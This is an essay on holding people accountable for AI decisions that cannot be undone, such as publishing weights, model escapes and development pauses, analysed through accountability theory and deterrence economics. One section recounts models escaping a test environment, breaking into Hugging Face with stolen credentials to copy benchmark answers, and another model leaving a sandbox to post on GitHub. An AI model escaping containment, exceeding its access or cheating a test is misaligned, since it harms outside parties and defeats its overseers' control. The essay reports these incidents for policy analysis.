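# Accountability for AI Decisions That Cannot Be Undone: Deterrence, Records and Review

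## Irreversible AI decisions and the meaning of accountability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. US laws and bills usually set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, and only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build models that large. These companies make a release decision when they decide that a model is ready for outsiders or for serious work inside the company. A company or a government makes a pause decision when it holds a model back or slows its development.

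Most AI decisions can be corrected. If a chatbot gives customers bad tax advice, its maker can fix the model and compensate the customers. A few decisions cannot be undone, and courts, regulators and voters usually act after the damage is past repair. Whether their action is still useful then depends first on what it means to hold somebody to account.

### Actor, forum and consequences

Accountability is hard to define. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and a forum that holds the actor to account. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and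 justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

Under Bovens's definition, a company that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but it has not yet been accountable if nobody in particular can question the report and act on the answers. The company need not actually face consequences, because the possibility of a sanction is enough to distinguish accountability from merely giving information. Nor do the consequences have to be legal. A minister may have to resign, for example, or bad publicity may end an official's career.

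A US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 shows how easily one element of accountability, the obligation to appear, can be missing. Senator Josh Hawley, the chair, had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to discuss AI systems that hack into other people's computers. Altman declined, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), and OpenAI pointed to dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress. The senators had a forum and questions ready, but the invitation did not oblige him to attend. The day before, AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values at the White House, which President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim told the hearing that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments alone.

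Bovens also describes a difficulty on the actor's side, the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation, and outsiders struggle to work out who did what. A forum can judge the organisation as a whole, blame the person at the top, blame every member, or weigh each person's own contribution. For an AI release, weighing individual contributions would mean working out how much responsibility belongs to the researchers who trained the model, the staff who tested it, the executive who approved it and the board that let the approval stand.

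Timing is especially important when a decision cannot be undone. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor answers for a decision after making it (ex post). Control is the wider idea, and it includes means of steering conduct beforehand (ex ante), such as orders, rules and financial incentives. An agency that must approve a drug before anyone can sell it exercises control ex ante, while a court that hears an injured patient's claim works ex post. The distinction is not always clear. Some forums can veto an actor's decision, and a committee of Denmark's parliament makes ministers justify their positions before they negotiate in Brussels. Bovens also observes that many actors expect a bad verdict and adjust their policies to avoid it, so the prospect of a later review can influence the original decision.

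### Three running cases

A decision is irreversible when its main effects cannot be undone afterwards, whatever resources the deciders could spend. The definition covers only main effects because almost every decision leaves some trace. Compensation does not count as undoing an effect, so a decision that causes a death is irreversible even if the company responsible can compensate the family.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, is the clearest example of an AI decision that cannot be undone. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can delete the file from its website but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. A developer can, however, switch off a model that stays on its own servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered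 Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company had switched both off for every customer. This permanence does not make publication a mistake, because the benefits, including those to people who defend computer systems, are just as permanent as the risks.

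The second case is a model that escapes control while its developer is using it internally. People decide to run the model with certain access and safeguards and accept some chance that it will escape, though nobody decides that it should. They can correct the error as long as they can find every copy and shut it down. They lose that ability if the model copies itself to machines out of their reach or does damage too large for any company to repair or compensate for.

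A limited version of this happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), published on 21 July and updated over the following week, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of the ability to break into computer systems. To measure that ability in full, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the filters that guard its public products. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could only install software packages, through an intermediary server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to work their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection.

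From there the models looked for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. They broke into its servers with stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, and copied the solutions from its live database. They also used accounts on four other services, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, but by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion on its own systems and begun reconstructing it with open-source models that it ran itself.

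This was a near miss. It caused limited harm, of a kind that money can make good, but revealed a risk of far greater harm. OpenAI could still shut the prototype down, and it deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off its researchers' access. The reduced safeguards make the episode weaker evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use, but they do not excuse the containment failure, because OpenAI had lowered the models' refusals on purpose and was relying on the isolated environment to contain them.

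The third case is a two-year pause in the development of frontier models. A government that orders a pause can lift it at any time, and companies can resume work, but neither can recover the lost time or whatever the models would have done in it. That might have included a treatment found sooner or a lead kept over a rival country that did not stop.

A review is more useful when the decision can still be reversed. If a review after six months finds that a two-year pause was a mistake, ending the pause saves the other eighteen months. A review six months after dangerous weights were published cannot undo the release, because copies are already out, and the same goes for an escape that nobody managed to contain. The harm from a pause also builds up gradually, and the people who can end the pause can see it happening. The serious exception is a rival using the pause to gain a position that nobody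 could later contest. Ending the pause would not then restore the old situation, so the pause would be about as final as publication. How likely that is depends on how close the rivals are and whether they pause too.

The US Commerce Department withdrew its order on Anthropic's models on 30 June, in a letter telling the company that it no longer needed a licence. Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the standoff had lasted 18 days. Anthropic could offer the models again, but its customers could not get those 18 days back.

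### Who takes these decisions

Companies make most irreversible AI decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee review serious risks under the company's own policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company also pauses models on its own initiative. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it described a separate incident. As Axios noted in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had paused a pre-release model that escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. After the break-in, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what had happened. Bovens would count this as self-imposed accountability, in which the actor chooses who questions it.

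Governments have begun to make pause decisions too. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic with an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. The licence requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department was exercising control over Anthropic, but it also had its own pause decision to explain. When Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government had not made the order public, so outsiders had to judge it from the company's description.

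### The laws, and what Congress did after July

Three US states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, take effect in January 2027, though the Illinois law's main duties, including a yearly outside audit, start only in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three. All of them put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require reports of serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident; New York sets the number of people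 at 100. All three laws list a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe. None of them requires a developer to get permission before a release. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Such an order would work far better on a model that runs only on a company's servers than on one whose weights have been published. In Congress, the main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July 2026, which would replace the state rules on catastrophic risk with a national standard. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed a referral to two House committees on the day the bill was introduced and no action since.

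The OpenAI incident did not produce the bill, despite the timing. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released a draft of the wider package seven weeks earlier, on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The incident did give Congress a concrete case. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, who said that a leading AI system had that week broken out of its developer's testing environment and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". The bill would cover internal use as well as public release. Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house, and violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million each per day, according to *FRONTIER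 Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office.

Also in the week of the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an emergency shutdown. Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). By the time of Hawley's hearing in September, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems, including government websites.

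The proposals differ most on whether anyone should be able to block a release in advance. The June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over a release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Of the measures before Congress, only a power to block a release could stop dangerous weights from getting out. Incident reports and daily fines would apply after copies were already in circulation.

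## Why deterrence might be the main value of accountability once a decision cannot be undone

A fine imposed after a model's weights are released may still do some good, because a company that expects to be fined may decide not to release its weights. On this view, holding people accountable after an irreversible decision is useful mainly as deterrence, meaning that the expected penalty influences decisions that have not been made yet.

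### What accountability can do

A forum that examines a decision after the event can reverse it, make the decider compensate the people who suffered, and punish the decider simply because the decider deserves it. An inquiry can teach others to decide better, and voters or a board can remove a bad decider from office. Hearing the decider's explanation may also preserve legitimacy, the political scientists' term for public confidence in whoever holds power. The prospect of any of this can also deter bad decisions.

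Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, gave a slightly different list of functions, drawn from government: democratic control, integrity, improvement through learning, legitimacy and catharsis. By catharsis he meant that a public hearing after a disaster can help to close a tragic period by letting victims voice their grievances and the people responsible explain themselves. Deterrence is part of integrity and learning on this list, rather than a separate function. Officials who must give an account in public are less likely to abuse their powers. Parliamentary inquiries into failures also "cast their shadow ahead", he wrote, and may lead managers far from the original incident to change their procedures.

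### The argument by elimination

The case for putting deterrence first goes through the functions and strikes out those that an irreversible decision leaves useless.

1. Holding a decider to account after the event can correct, compensate, punish as deserved, teach, remove, legitimate or deter.
2. Nobody can correct an irreversible decision.
3. Nobody can compensate for most of the harm when the harm is very large.
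4. Teaching deciders and removing bad ones helps only if somebody will face a similar decision later.
5. Punishing people because they deserve it has no value apart from its effects, and legitimacy depends mostly on the other functions.
6. Deterrence acts before the decision, so it survives even when the decision is irreversible.
7. Deterrence is therefore the main value that accountability retains for a large, irreversible decision with no successor.

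This kind of argument can show that deterrence remains a reason for accountability without showing that the deterrence is strong. If deciders hardly notice the threat of a penalty, accountability does little good when a decision cannot be undone.

The premise that correction is impossible holds fully for published weights. It holds for an escaped model only once the developer has lost control of it. OpenAI had not lost control of its escaped model in July 2026. For a pause, the premise holds only for the months that have already passed.

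How far compensation falls short depends on the harm. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the size at which the heaviest state duties begin, would need two years of revenue to pay for $1 billion of damage. A much larger harm would leave it judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owed. Published weights add a problem of proof, because a victim may have to trace the damage through strangers who retrained the model and misused it. A pause makes victims hard to identify, because if a treatment arrives two years late, nobody can say with confidence which patients it would have saved. Partial payment still helps, since a family that has lost its main earner is better off with some money than with none.

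The premise about teaching and removal depends on what counts as a similar decision. Publishing a model's weights is final for that model, but its developer will probably soon have to decide about another. Lessons from a model's escape are useful as long as people still control the next system. A government that regrets a pause may face the same choice again when stronger models appear.

Bovens gives some support to the premise about legitimacy, since he treats legitimacy as the product of control, integrity and improvement together. But in his later article he adds that people may accept authority more readily when officials have to explain themselves and citizens can ask questions. That benefit remains when a decision cannot be undone. A government that ordered a two-year pause and published its reasons would have a better claim to public trust than one that kept the order secret, even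 after the two years had passed.

### Threats and their execution

Deterrence does act before the decision, as stated in the sixth premise, but it suits some cases better than others. Publishing weights is a deliberate act by identifiable people on a known date, so the threat of a penalty can influence their decision. With an escape, the threat can influence only the earlier choices about access and safeguards. An official considering a pause may fear blame whether or not they pause, and deterrence then pushes them towards whichever choice looks safer for them personally.

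Expecting to answer for a decision can also make it worse. Bovens describes an experiment by Adelberg and Batson (1978) in which people divided scholarship money among poor students, with too little for everyone. Participants who knew they would have to account for their choices gave each applicant about the same amount, so most grants were too small to keep a student at university. Those who did not expect scrutiny concentrated the money on the neediest students and gave them enough to stay. An AI executive who expects a hostile inquiry may similarly choose the course that is easiest to defend, even if it is not the safest.

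A penalty can influence only decisions that people have yet to make. By the time a court fines a company for publishing dangerous weights, the threat has already failed to deter that company, and collecting the fine can affect only its later decisions or those of other developers. So carrying out a penalty, like teaching, can improve decisions only if similar ones follow. Of the three, only the threat can influence the irreversible decision itself. For that, deciders have to believe in it beforehand, which depends partly on how likely they think they are to face the penalty.

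### Punishment with no future to protect

The premise that desert has no value of its own is one side of an old dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, substantially revised March 2026) describes the main division as between consequentialists, who justify punishment by its results, and retributivists, who justify it as the response that wrongdoing deserves.

The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham regarded all punishment as an evil in itself, which a state may inflict only to prevent a greater evil. He concluded that if an offence could never happen again, punishing it would be useless and would only add one evil to another.

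Immanuel Kant imagined a last case too, and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose that the people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Kant held that they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he received what his deeds deserved, even though this would make no future islander safer. An AI catastrophe that permanently ended the development of such systems would raise the same question. Bentham's reasoning would give the survivors no ground for punishing the people who caused it, unless punishment still prevented other kinds of wrongdoing, while Kant would insist on punishing them.

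J.J.C. Smart extended the forward-looking view from punishment to blame in general. His paper "Free-will, Praise and Blame" (1961), quoted at length in Jefferson's *Instrumentalism About Moral Responsibility Revisited* (2018), compares a stupid boy and a lazy boy who both fail to do their homework. Threats and promises make no difference to the stupid boy, but the lazy boy responds to them, so holding him responsible has a practical point. The same reasoning would put the blame for a bad release on people whose conduct the prospect of blame could have changed. That would include an executive who ignored a test result to meet a launch date, but not an engineer who could not have known about the flaw.

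Retributivists give several explanations of why wrongdoers deserve punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the one closest to a victim's point of view holds that an offender owes the victim a moral debt, which returning stolen money does not settle. Other retributivists see punishment as communication, through which a political community condemns a wrong and calls the wrongdoer to answer for it. On either view, holding the wrongdoer accountable matters just as much when nobody can reverse the decision or compensate for it, and the size of the harm makes it more urgent.

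Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) objects to the forward-looking view without relying on a theory of desert. Strawson argues that blame's usefulness in regulating behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for the practice as people understand it. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Blame and punishment express attitudes like resentment, and someone who uses them purely to manage behaviour has stopped treating the offender as a fellow member of a moral community.

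Suppose two companies release models that cause the same number of deaths. One ran every test it could think of but missed a flaw, while the other overruled its own testers. The bereaved would have much more reason to resent the second company, and they would not be thinking about how their resentment might affect the next release.

Strawson opposes deterrence less completely than he first appears to. He said that it was far from wrong to emphasise the usefulness of blame, and that people may have good reason to drop or change a practice if their beliefs about its usefulness prove false. McGeer (2014) even reads him as a consequentialist. *Optimism About Moral Responsibility*, a later defence of the view he criticised, starts from the point that he thought the view left out people's emotional reactions but did not reject it outright.

 

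Jefferson fills the gap that *Optimism About Moral Responsibility* addresses by justifying the practice of blame as a whole instead of each act of blame. In her view, holding people responsible is worthwhile if it generally makes them more responsive to moral reasons, even if a particular act of blame improves nobody. Someone who justifies punishment by its future effects therefore has a reason to punish even after an irreversible decision, because the penalty is part of a practice that works overall. That reason is weaker if the decision caused a catastrophe that ended most of what the practice was protecting.

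H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, took a position between the two camps by asking separately what justifies a system of punishment, who may be punished, and how severely. He justified the system by its future benefits. Gardner explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility Introduction to the Second Edition* that Hart began from the thought that punishment has high costs and many casualties, so it needs benefits to make up for them. Hart answered the second question by looking at past conduct, since only people who have broken the law may be punished. Pomona College's *Hart's combined theory* quotes his test case, Nazi Germany, where some laws forbade helping persecuted people. Punishing people who had not even broken those laws would have been a further injustice, so limiting punishment to offenders has value even when the law is bad.

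Under Hart's split, a legislature could create penalties mainly to deter reckless AI releases, but a court could not impose them on anyone who had not acted recklessly.

### A series of decisions, a truthful record and the wrong defendant

Most AI decisions belong to a series, so it seems premature to rule out learning as a benefit of accountability. Suppose, for illustration, that a company makes 20 releases, each with a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18%. If a review after the fifth release halves the risk of the other fifteen, the total falls to about 12%. A threatened penalty that halves the risk from the first release onwards lowers it to about 9.5%. The review provides nearly three quarters of the reduction that the threat does. With a single release, the review comes too late to reduce the risk, whereas the threat still cuts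 it from 1% to 0.5%.

A defender of deterrence can reply that the review only helps if it comes early and finds something. Misuse of published weights may take a year to become visible, and the developer may have published two more models by then. A company can also learn that a practice is dangerous and continue it because a competitor is close behind. Bovens himself thinks that organisations learn partly because they could be sanctioned. The objection still holds where mistakes show up quickly and are survivable, as with OpenAI's near miss. In those cases, learning may well do more good than any penalty.

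A truthful account of what happened also has value when no sanction follows. Bovens includes South Africa's truth commissions among his examples of catharsis, and people who have lost relatives in a disaster often want to know who knew what, and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point from critics of the communicative theory of punishment, who argue that a formal conviction can condemn a wrong by itself, so the theory needs some other reason for adding prison or a fine.

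A record of what happened is useful for more than improving later decisions, because the bereaved would want the truth even if nobody ever trained another model. Deterrence can conflict with learning the truth, because people who expect punishment have a reason to write little down and admit less. A severe threat may therefore keep some of the truth from the public. The truth still has value after an irreversible decision, provided that somebody survives to hear it.

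The last objection is that a forum that cares only about deterrence might punish someone who was not at fault. If it punished nobody after a catastrophe, later decision-makers would conclude that its threat was empty. So if investigators cannot work out who was at fault, the forum has a reason to punish somebody visible. Bovens recounts a milder example from politics, in which Derek Lewis, the head of the British Prison Service, lost his job over an escape by IRA prisoners although he had met almost all the performance targets in his contract.

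Smart accepted that punishing an innocent person would be right if it had the best consequences. Other consequentialists reply that officials could never reliably recognise such cases, so they should act as if punishing the innocent were always wrong. Critics answer that this still makes the protection of the innocent depend on its effects. Hart's restriction avoids this problem, but he recognised that it could weaken deterrence. According to notes on his theory from Pomona College, abolishing excuses might deter more crime, because people would take more care if they knew no excuse would help them. Hart concluded that excuses must rest on justice. An executive who took every reasonable precaution should therefore escape punishment, even if convicting her would frighten her competitors into taking more care.

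Even when the forum has the right person, punishing them may be hard to justify. Finkelstein and Katz (2022) ask whether a sincere threat that fails to deter makes it permissible to carry the threat out. They compare this to the Cold War debate over nuclear deterrence, in which the threatened retaliation would have come after deterrence had failed. Farrell (*Justification of Deterrent Violence*, 2022) finds it far from obvious that warning people of a harm justifies inflicting it on those who ignore the warning. Quinn (*Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, 1985) offers one answer. He describes punishment as basically a practice of threats made in self-protection, and derives the right to punish from the right to make such threats. But he denies that deterring others is enough to justify punishing somebody, since that would use the person as a means. Otsuka (*Quinn on punishment and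 using persons as means*, 1996) disputes that denial.

The problem is also practical when no further decision will follow. A forum that punishes only for future benefit has no reason to carry out its threat after the last decision, and a clever decider can foresee this. The threat is more believable if the public and the courts also think that wrongdoers deserve punishment, because they would then carry it out anyway. Strawson made a similar point when he wrote that nobody can understand how blame works without remembering that it expresses real attitudes. Deterrence may therefore depend on the retributive beliefs set aside in the argument by elimination.

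Deterrence may be the largest value of accountability after the fact when a decision is irreversible, the possible harm is very great and few similar decisions will follow. It is not the only value, since a truthful account is still worth having and, if the retributivists are right, so is a deserved penalty. But knowing only that deterrence is one value among several gives a legislature little help in choosing between fines, inquiries and advance approval. Whether deterrence is the largest value depends on how far the threat of a penalty changes what companies and governments do.

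## The conditions under which a later penalty changes a decision

### Becker's model

Economists usually predict the effect of a threatened penalty with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original article, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

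The calculation needs three numbers: the gain from the offence (g), the probability of punishment (p) and the size of the punishment in money (f). The threat deters a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average result, when the expected penalty, p × f, is greater than g. A risk-neutral company that stood to gain $20 billion from releasing a model early would hold back if it faced a certain fine of $21 billion, or a 10% chance of a fine of $210 billion. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day comes to $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That is enough to make a company file an incident report, but it would not outweigh a gain of $20 billion.

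A larger fine costs the state almost nothing extra, but catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few people and fine them very heavily. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of capture.

Deterrence fails if the state cannot inflict the punishment it threatens, or if the offender does not mind it. For a later penalty to change a decision, decision-makers have to expect that they will be identified, that the penalty can be imposed on them, and that they will still have something to lose when it is. They also have to care, when deciding, about what happens to them later.

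### Identification and reach

OpenAI told the public that its model was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A less forthcoming developer might reasonably hope to go unidentified, especially if the harm came through published weights.

Some contributions to a disaster are too indirect for any court to trace. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a company that publishes details of how it trained its model. Weaker rivals use the details to catch up, and the leading companies respond by moving faster and taking less care. If a leading company's model then causes a disaster, the company that published the details has added to the risk, but nobody could sensibly sue it.

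Some deciders are hard to penalize even though everyone knows who they are. A court can order a foreign developer to pay but will struggle to collect if the developer has few assets in the country where the harm occurred. The law shields many governments from liability altogether. Weil adds that even where a government gives up this protection, its officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones, so the prospect of damages would have little effect on an official's decision about whether to pause.

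A large enough harm can leave no court to punish it. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a catastrophe well short of that might leave no working legal system. In Becker's model, the state chooses the probability and the size of punishment separately, but with AI the probability falls towards zero for the worst harms. It would also fall towards zero for people whom AI had made powerful enough to ignore the courts.

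Low odds of enforcement and an inability to pay call for different responses. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the terms "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer", which economists had used as synonyms. If a rich company has only a one in four chance of facing judgment, a court can in principle quadruple the penalty to compensate, but this would not further deter a company that could not pay the original penalty.

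### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard analysis of this inability to pay, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He observes that somebody with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes them liable for $30,000, because they lose everything either way. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, since the most it can lose is the $100 million. Having built the plant, it may also spend too little on safety. Liability therefore deters too little both when the company decides whether to do something dangerous and when it decides how carefully to do it.

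A company's expected liability can be far smaller than the expected harm from its decision. Suppose an AI company worth $800 billion would gain $20 billion by releasing a model now instead of waiting, and the release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the release is very bad for society. But the company can lose no more than the $800 billion it is worth, which makes its expected liability only $8 billion. That is less than the $20 billion gain, and the company releases the model.

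Now suppose the firm could halve the risk by spending $10 billion on a precaution, such as longer testing. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% reduces the expected harm to society by $50 billion but the firm's expected liability by only $4 billion, so the firm skips the precaution.

These figures hold only if a court would certainly make the firm pay after a catastrophe. If enforcement is only 50% likely, because the cause is in doubt or the courts might not be functioning, the firm's expected liability falls to $4 billion and the precaution is worth only $2 billion to it.

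| | Society | Firm, enforcement certain | Firm, enforcement 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss from releasing now | $100 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected loss avoided by the $10 billion precaution | $50 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Risk of catastrophe above which release is a bad bargain | 0.2% | 2.5% | 5% |

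The bottom row matters most for a firm that is unsure of the risk. Society would want the firm to hold back once the chance of catastrophe passed 0.2%, but the threat of liability holds it back only above 2.5%, or above 5% if enforcement is doubtful. Between 0.2% and the liability threshold, the firm can estimate the danger correctly, follow every financial incentive the law gives it, and still release.

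A legislature cannot close the gap by raising the penalty for the catastrophe. A tenfold increase in damages, to $100 trillion, would leave the firm's expected liability at $8 billion. Larger firms are easier to deter. In this example, a firm worth more than $2 trillion, as a few of the largest technology companies are, would expect to lose money on the release at a 1% risk if enforcement were certain. The threat therefore deters small developers least, and Shavell's model predicts that a company with few enough assets will take no care when the law makes it pay for every accident.

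The effect of a later penalty also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that negligence gives poor companies a stronger reason to be careful, because taking the required care removes their liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

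In the example, suppose the precaution costs $6 billion and a court would treat it as the care the law required. Under strict liability it still saves the firm only $4 billion, so the firm skips it. Under negligence it saves the full $8 billion, so the firm pays for it. But the negligence rule does not discourage the release. The firm releases the model with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and no liability, leaving everyone else with $50 billion in expected harm.

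The firm in this example cares only about money, an assumption that is unfair to most executives. Many of them would dread causing deaths, and a $10 trillion catastrophe might well kill people they know. These motives could prevent a reckless release, but they would exist without any law. Shavell discusses several ways to strengthen the legal threat itself, including compulsory insurance and criminal penalties.

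### Penalties that arrive too late

Large lawsuits take years. If the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, an expected liability of $8 billion due in ten years is worth about $3.1 billion to it today. Its financial incentive to take precautions shrinks in the same proportion, even before accounting for doubts about enforcement.

For people, the effect of delay is less clear. *Deterrence*, a review by the American criminologist Daniel Nagin, points out that it always pays to put off a fine, but that somebody facing prison may rationally prefer to get it over with. There is little research on the speed of punishment, partly because speed is hard to measure. The effect is clearer when the penalty would come after somebody has stopped caring about the outcome. A chief executive who plans to sell her shares and retire next year has little to fear from a judgment that will ruin the company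 in ten years. The same is true of one who expects AI to make today's companies and fortunes irrelevant within five years.

Economists call this last-period behaviour. People behave well partly because they will meet the same customers, regulators or voters again, and the incentive weakens as the last meeting approaches. A company can reach its last period while it is still making decisions. If its model has escaped and already done more damage than the company can pay for, the owners have no financial reason to spend money hunting down the remaining copies, even though the harm may still be growing.

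*Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2002) shows that a government might deliberately leave offenders with nothing left to lose. In the model, people with a fixed amount of wealth can offend twice, and the government wants to prevent both offences as cheaply as possible. Its best plan is to threaten to take everything for the first offence and nothing for the second. Anyone caught once will therefore offend again, but the plan still works in the model because the threat is large enough to prevent the first offence.

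If somebody commits the first offence anyway, and a second would do great harm, the government does better to leave the offender some money so that it still has something to threaten them with. Anyone who foresees this will take the original threat less seriously. After an AI disaster that a company had survived, a court would face a similar choice between taking all of the company's assets and leaving it with a reason to be careful.

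### Gambling for resurrection

A decision-maker who expects to lose anyway may stop taking care, or may even take a gamble that is bad for everyone else. Suppose an AI company is a few months from bankruptcy and its owners will get nothing if it closes. It could release a model it has not finished testing, with a 10% chance of a success worth $30 billion to the owners and a 5% chance of $1 trillion in harm. The gamble is worth $3 billion to the owners, because if it fails they lose nothing they would otherwise have kept. Everyone else faces an expected loss of $50 billion.

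Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) studies a leader who knows far more about a war than the citizens do. Because the citizens cannot tell whether going to war was sensible when the leader decided on it, they have to judge by the result, and they sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But a leader who is losing a war knows that peace on present terms means losing office, and so continues a war that a well-informed public would end, hoping for a change of luck.

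In this model, the threat of removal works as intended on the leader's decision to start a war but distorts the decision to end it. A minister who had ordered a two-year pause on frontier models could be in the same position. If the public would treat an early end as proof that the pause had been a mistake, the minister has a reason to keep it going and hope that some alarming discovery justifies it. Fear of that judgment could also lead the minister to resist a review that might still keep the remaining months from being wasted.

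Harsher penalties can lead to worse decisions. *Rulers and Generals*, a game-theoretic study of military command, models generals who expect severe punishment if their ruler dismisses them. The ruler judges a general's competence from battles, so the general chooses tactics with that judgment in mind. In some outcomes of the model, this leads generals to ignore what they know about the state of the war.

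### The credibility of the threat

So far the punisher has always been willing to punish, but punishment is costly and cannot undo the harm. Emons considers a fine that only transfers money, so that society gains nothing by collecting it, and that has a small collection cost. After the offence, a rational government will not collect the fine. The offender can foresee this, so the threat is empty and the offence goes ahead. Even a small cost is enough to produce this result, because collecting the fine brings no benefit to outweigh it.

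The same difficulty affects many public promises. Econlib, an online economics library, gives an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in which a government wants to keep people from living on a flood plain. The government can announce that it will not protect anyone who builds there, but people expect it to give in once their houses are standing, so they build. Unless the government can bind itself in advance, its announcement will not keep them away, even if it is sincere.

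AI companies could become a similar case. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, or to refuse relief to the victims of a major disaster. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depended on one developer's models, bankrupting it would harm them too. In the worked example, the firm's owners might then expect to keep part of their $800 billion even after a catastrophe, which would reduce their expected loss to less than $8 billion.

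Punishment after the fact can still serve a purpose when others are watching. *Time-Consistent Criminal Sanctions* (Boadway, Marceau and Marchand, 1994) compares an authority that deals with crime once with one that deals with it repeatedly. An authority that cannot commit to a penalty in advance and acts only once imposes a minimal penalty and deters nobody. If crimes and enforcement recur, it can build a reputation, and each penalty then serves partly to make the next threat credible. A court that fined a developer heavily for a limited escape would show other developers what to expect.

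An authority's reputation for punishing deters only people who expect to face the same authority in a similar position. A developer in another country may learn very little from a penalty in California. Reputation also matters only if there will be future cases. Without them, the threat of a penalty would depend on the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment, or on rules that leave officials no choice.

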